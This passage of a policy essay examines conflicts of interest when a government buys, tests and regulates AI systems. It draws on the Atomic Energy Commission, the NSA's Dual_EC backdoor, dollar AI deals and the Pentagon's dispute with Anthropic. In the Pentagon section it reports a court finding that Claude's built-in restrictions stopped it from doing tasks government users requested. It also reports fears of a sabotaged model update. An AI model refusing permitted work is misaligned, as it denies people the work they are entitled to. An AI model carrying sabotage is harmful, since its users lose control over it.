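Its findings also raise a problem for the American threshold. When people broke the work into suitable steps, many models scanned code about equally well, including some slightly behind the best. A model below the NSA's threshold could therefore still be dangerous in skilled hands. Staff also found that the models reported possible flaws far faster than people could check them, and each real flaw then had to be repaired. The GPT-5.6 preview lasted twelve days, which is a short time for checking and repairing flaws.

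## When the buyer is also the tester and the regulator

Under a government-first rule, the same government would buy an AI system, test it and decide whether anyone else may have it. These roles can corrupt one another in at least four ways. An agency that has staked money and reputation on a system needs it to work. An agency that depends on a cheap supplier has a reason to overlook its faults. A tester may want to use the capability that makes a product dangerous. Officials can use their power over a company's product to get something else from the company. There is an American case of each, though the evidence is weakest for dependence on a supplier.

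### Sunk costs at the Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made the US Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both promoting nuclear power and protecting the public from its dangers. The commission paid for reactor research, helped companies build early plants and then decided whether plants were safe enough to run. It was more a sponsor than a buyer of commercial reactors, but it had as much at stake in their success as a buyer would.

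In 1957 the commission published an estimate that the worst reactor accident might kill 3,400 people. An update in the mid-1960s, for the larger reactors companies were then planning, suggested many times more deaths. The commission withheld the update until 1973. It had an argument for withholding it, because the figures assumed that nearly everything went wrong at once and did not estimate how unlikely that was. But a regulator with no interest in selling reactors could have published the figures with that explanation.

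The commission faced a harder choice over emergency cooling. A reactor core that loses its cooling water can melt, so plants have emergency systems that pump in more. In 1970 and 1971 engineers tested such a system on a small model in Idaho, and most of the emergency water escaped without reaching the core. The model was too small to prove that a real reactor would behave the same way. Dozens of plants were already running or under construction, and the commission issued interim rules that allowed licensing to continue. At public hearings from 1972, scientists from its own laboratories admitted they had doubts when opponents questioned them. The final rules, issued in December 1973, were somewhat stricter.

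The commission's regulators also relied on its reactor developers for safety research, but the developers preferred to spend the money on a new type of reactor. When Congress abolished the commission in 1974, it gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission with its own research office, and reactor development to a different agency. The split was an improvement, but most of the new regulator's staff came from the old commission. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential inquiry found that some of the old commission's attitude of promoting nuclear power had survived.

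### The NSA and Dual_EC

Encryption depends on random numbers that nobody else can guess. In 2006 NIST, the federal measurement agency, published a standard with four methods for generating them. The NSA had written one of these, Dual_EC. The NSA's two jobs, protecting American communications and breaking into other people's, conflict here.

Dual_EC uses two public points on a mathematical curve, P and Q. From a secret number s, the generator calculates sQ, most of which it gives out as the random number, and sP, which determines the next secret number. Suppose whoever chose the points knows a number d such that P = dQ. That person can take one output, try all 65,536 possibilities for the 16 missing bits, which an ordinary computer can do quickly, and multiply each result by d. Since d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, the correct guess reveals the next secret number and therefore everything the generator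 will produce afterwards. For anyone who doesn't know d, the calculation is believed to be infeasible.

Two Microsoft researchers pointed out this possibility in 2007, but NIST kept Dual_EC in the standard. In September 2013, citing documents leaked by former contractor Edward Snowden, newspapers reported that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards, including Dual_EC. NIST then advised people to stop using Dual_EC and later removed it. Nobody has publicly proved that the NSA kept d, but the agency chose the points and had an obvious use for the number.

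The law required NIST to consult the NSA, which had far more cryptographers. NIST therefore depended on an adviser whose work it couldn't fully check. Others besides the NSA may also have done damage. In 2015 the network company Juniper disclosed that intruders had altered its firewall software, and researchers found that the intruders had replaced the Q in Juniper's version of Dual_EC with a different one.

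The American order of June 2026 creates a similar conflict by letting the NSA's director decide which AI models hack well enough to need early review. In August the agency said it wanted access to "all" models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The NSA must assess the danger of powerful hacking models, but it could also use them. Rather than making the agency lenient, this might lead it to set the threshold too low, or keep models in review too long, to get more of them early. There is no public evidence that it has done either, but outsiders can't check a classified threshold. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch errors.

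### AI for a dollar

In August 2025 GSA, the federal purchasing agency, announced that each agency could have OpenAI's ChatGPT for a year for $1. Anthropic matched the price, and Google offered its Gemini models for 47 cents per agency. Anthropic's agreement covered Congress and the courts as well as the executive branch, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

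These were good deals for taxpayers in the first year. They were also an ordinary sales tactic, since staff who have built their work around one product are reluctant to change. Suppose a labour office gives 2,000 employees a one-dollar assistant, and replacing it would later take each of them three days, at $300 a day. If the office's own testers find a serious fault, replacing the assistant would cost the office $1.8 million. The vendor could also raise its price by nearly that much before switching would save the office money.

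No one has shown that a dollar deal made an agency test less carefully. The best evidence on dependence comes from February 2026, when President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The government's personnel office blocked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, immediately, and the Treasury removed it within a week. The health department told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which suggests it hadn't done so before. The Pentagon allowed itself 180 days. Most civilian agencies therefore seem to have been able to stop using Claude, at least when a president insisted, but the military had built it more deeply into its systems.

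Competition also helps, because an agency can keep two products in use and move between them when several vendors offer similar prices. Before signing, it could also ask what the price will be after the first year, and include the cost of leaving when it compares products. A discount is most dangerous for a system like the unemployment software, where the office may have laid off the people who used to do the work.

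### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The order to stop using Claude came out of a dispute over contract terms. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that barred its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

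On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he said, the Pentagon would label the company a "supply chain risk", or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Congress had written the label with saboteurs and foreign spies in mind. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the label and ordered military contractors to end all business with the company, even business unrelated to defence.

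The strong part of the Pentagon's case is about control. A commander can't renegotiate a contract during an operation, and voters can remove a president but not a company's executives. AFPI, a think tank that supported the government in court, argues that a company can't expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". The government's lawyer told the appeals court that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The court later noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026).

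The technical part of the Pentagon's case for the supply-risk label is weak. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that one of the appeals judges called Claude "a fundamental black box". That is equally true of the models the Pentagon buys from other companies, so it can't explain why only Anthropic got the label. The Pentagon also claimed at first that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. Anthropic produced evidence, which the government didn't rebut, that it can't access a model once the military has installed it. The government then argued that the company might supply a sabotaged update.

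Hegseth used two laws, and Anthropic challenged the labels in two courts, which disagreed about why he had acted.

| | District court in San Francisco, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the label | Section 3252 of Title 10, on military purchasing | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for its public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential |
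| Risk of interference | No evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its model | Reasonable to fear that it might change Claude's design |
| Procedure | Anthropic had no fair hearing beforehand | Prompt notice and a fair chance to object |
| Result | Label unlawful | Label lawful, by two votes to one |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin relied heavily on the timing. The four-page memorandum justifying the label was dated one business day after Hegseth announced the label. Two days after that date, the official who wrote the memorandum emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. By April the government was discussing with Anthropic how to use the company's new Mythos model. Lin concluded that officials who really feared sabotage would not have behaved like this.

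The majority in Washington deferred more to the government. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The same court had refused in April to suspend the blacklisting, weighing one company's financial losses against the risk of judges managing military technology during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

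For now, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Lin's ruling blocks the ban across the rest of the government and also blocks the order that contractors end unrelated business with Anthropic. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court for a rehearing, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision as of late November.

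Whichever court is right about motive, both accounts begin with a disagreement over contract terms and end with an official finding about security. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could have bought from another vendor, and Hegseth had told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many to choose from. The label went further than a change of vendor. Anthropic estimated that the measures together would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars if they took effect.

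Under a government-first rule, a finding like this could keep a product off the whole market. Even an official acting in good faith would struggle to show that a refusal was about safety if the same department was negotiating terms with the company that week. Conner's article for the Center for American Progress warns that officials might also secretly demand changes to what a model says as a condition of releasing it. He presents this as easy to imagine, not as something that has happened.

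### When a buyer tests well

However, a buyer that will suffer if a product fails has a strong reason to test it, and can often see things that outsiders can't. The court record that covers the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic also describes a sensible way to test Claude. Before approving each new version for operational use, the military and its cloud suppliers tried it on prompts that imitated real work and compared its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic didn't run or supervise these tests, and it couldn't see the military's prompts. An outside laboratory would have had trouble doing this because it wouldn't have known what the military planned to ask.

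A tester with a conflict of interest can still improve a product. In the 1970s the NSA advised on the encryption standard DES, and many outsiders suspected a hidden weakness. Around 1990, academics discovered a powerful method of attack and found that DES resisted it unusually well. Its designers had known about the method and kept it secret. But the NSA had also pressed for a shorter key, which made DES easier to break by trying every possible key. Outsiders took more than a decade to learn which parts of the design they could trust.

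The argument works best when failure harms the buyer. An army loses soldiers if its rifles jam, but a labour office saves money when it wrongly refuses a claim. Suppose its software wrongly refuses 500 people owed $3,000 each, and 100 of them appeal and win. The government keeps the $1.2 million it owed the other 400. Unless each successful appeal costs it more than $12,000 on top of the benefit, the errors leave it financially better off. If the software had wrongly paid 500 people instead, the government would have lost up to $1.5 million. The office therefore has a much stronger reason to look for wrongful payments than for wrongful refusals. Medicare's WISeR pilot gives private companies a similar incentive by paying them partly out of what they save.

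The buyer must also be able to see when the system fails. Hospital staff soon notice software that can't send a bill, but a labour office may never hear from people who give up after a refusal. And the buyer must still have an alternative to switch to, or a good test will be of little use.

Finally, the buyer has to be testing for the harm in question. The Pentagon has strong reason to find out whether a model gives its analysts wrong answers. It has less reason to care whether the same model misleads patients, and it may want a model that is dangerous because it hacks well. A test that is good evidence for the buyer's own purchase can therefore be poor evidence for wider approval. The Pentagon's memorandum also shows that good tests don't ensure good decisions. According to Lin, the Pentagon's record contained no explanation of why its own testing would fail to catch a hidden fault in Claude.

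### Who needs to be independent of whom

Reformers often ask for an "independent" tester without saying what the tester should be independent of. The main proposals each cut a different tie.

| Remedy | Who becomes independent of whom | What dependence remains |
|---|---|---|
| Separate agencies | The regulator, of the agency that buys or promotes the product | Both usually answer to the same president or cabinet |
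| Tester who reports to the legislature | The tester, of the officials running the purchase | The government can still cut the tester's staff |
| Federally funded research centres | The assessor, of the developer | The centre relies on government money |
| Published criteria | Companies, of officials' personal favour | The same officials apply the criteria |
| Liability that stays with the developer | Injured people, of the government's verdict | They still have to notice and prove the harm |

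Putting the buyer and the regulator in separate agencies is the natural answer to sunk costs, since the regulator then has no purchase of its own to defend. The nuclear example suggests that the regulator should also have its own research budget and some staff from elsewhere. Separation offers less protection against pressure from the head of government. In February 2026, agencies with no part in the Pentagon's contract stopped using Claude within days because the president told them to. A tester who reports to legislators, as the Pentagon's weapons-testing director does, at least gives someone outside the executive a chance to see an unwelcome result.

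In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists proposed using outside assessors to strengthen the American review of AI models. The Pentagon would choose qualified federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to check the standards used to judge frontier models. These centres do long-term technical work for the government and already have secure buildings and staff who work on AI and hacking. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

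This plan would work well against a developer that tries to buy a favourable report, but much less well against the NSA's interest in hacking. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would pick the assessors and already pays them for other work. An assessor that criticised the NSA's threshold would be criticising part of its main customer. The plan would be stronger if a different department, or Congress, chose and paid for the assessors and received their full reports. The federation admits that another layer of review takes time and money, which matters when the whole review lasts at most 30 days.

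The federation also wants NIST to consult the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, then publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. Demand for clarity is high. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* calls membership possibly one of the hottest tickets in corporate America. If the criteria covered any company running a regional power grid, a grid operator that officials rejected could cite the rule and ask why. Published criteria are the easiest protection against officials who trade approval for something else, but vague ones would hardly help. The supply chain risk law had a published definition, and two courts still reached opposite results on similar facts.

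Congress could also forbid officials from trading particular regulatory decisions for contract terms. In July 2026 a defence bill contained a ban on labelling an American company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026). A government-first rule could go further and bar the officials who approve a product from any part in negotiating its contract.

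Liability works even if every government body fails, because an injured person can sue the developer whatever the testers concluded. American law has sometimes limited that liability. In 1957, while the Atomic Energy Commission was promoting reactors, Congress capped total compensation for a nuclear accident at $560 million, of which taxpayers would pay $500 million. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that a military contractor can escape liability for a faulty design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor warned the government about any dangers that the contractor knew of and the government did not.

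If an insurer's customer sued over a wrongful refusal, a vendor that had passed a government trial would be tempted to make a similar argument. A government-first rule should therefore state that passing the trial is no defence, so the vendor still has a reason to look for faults the labour office missed.
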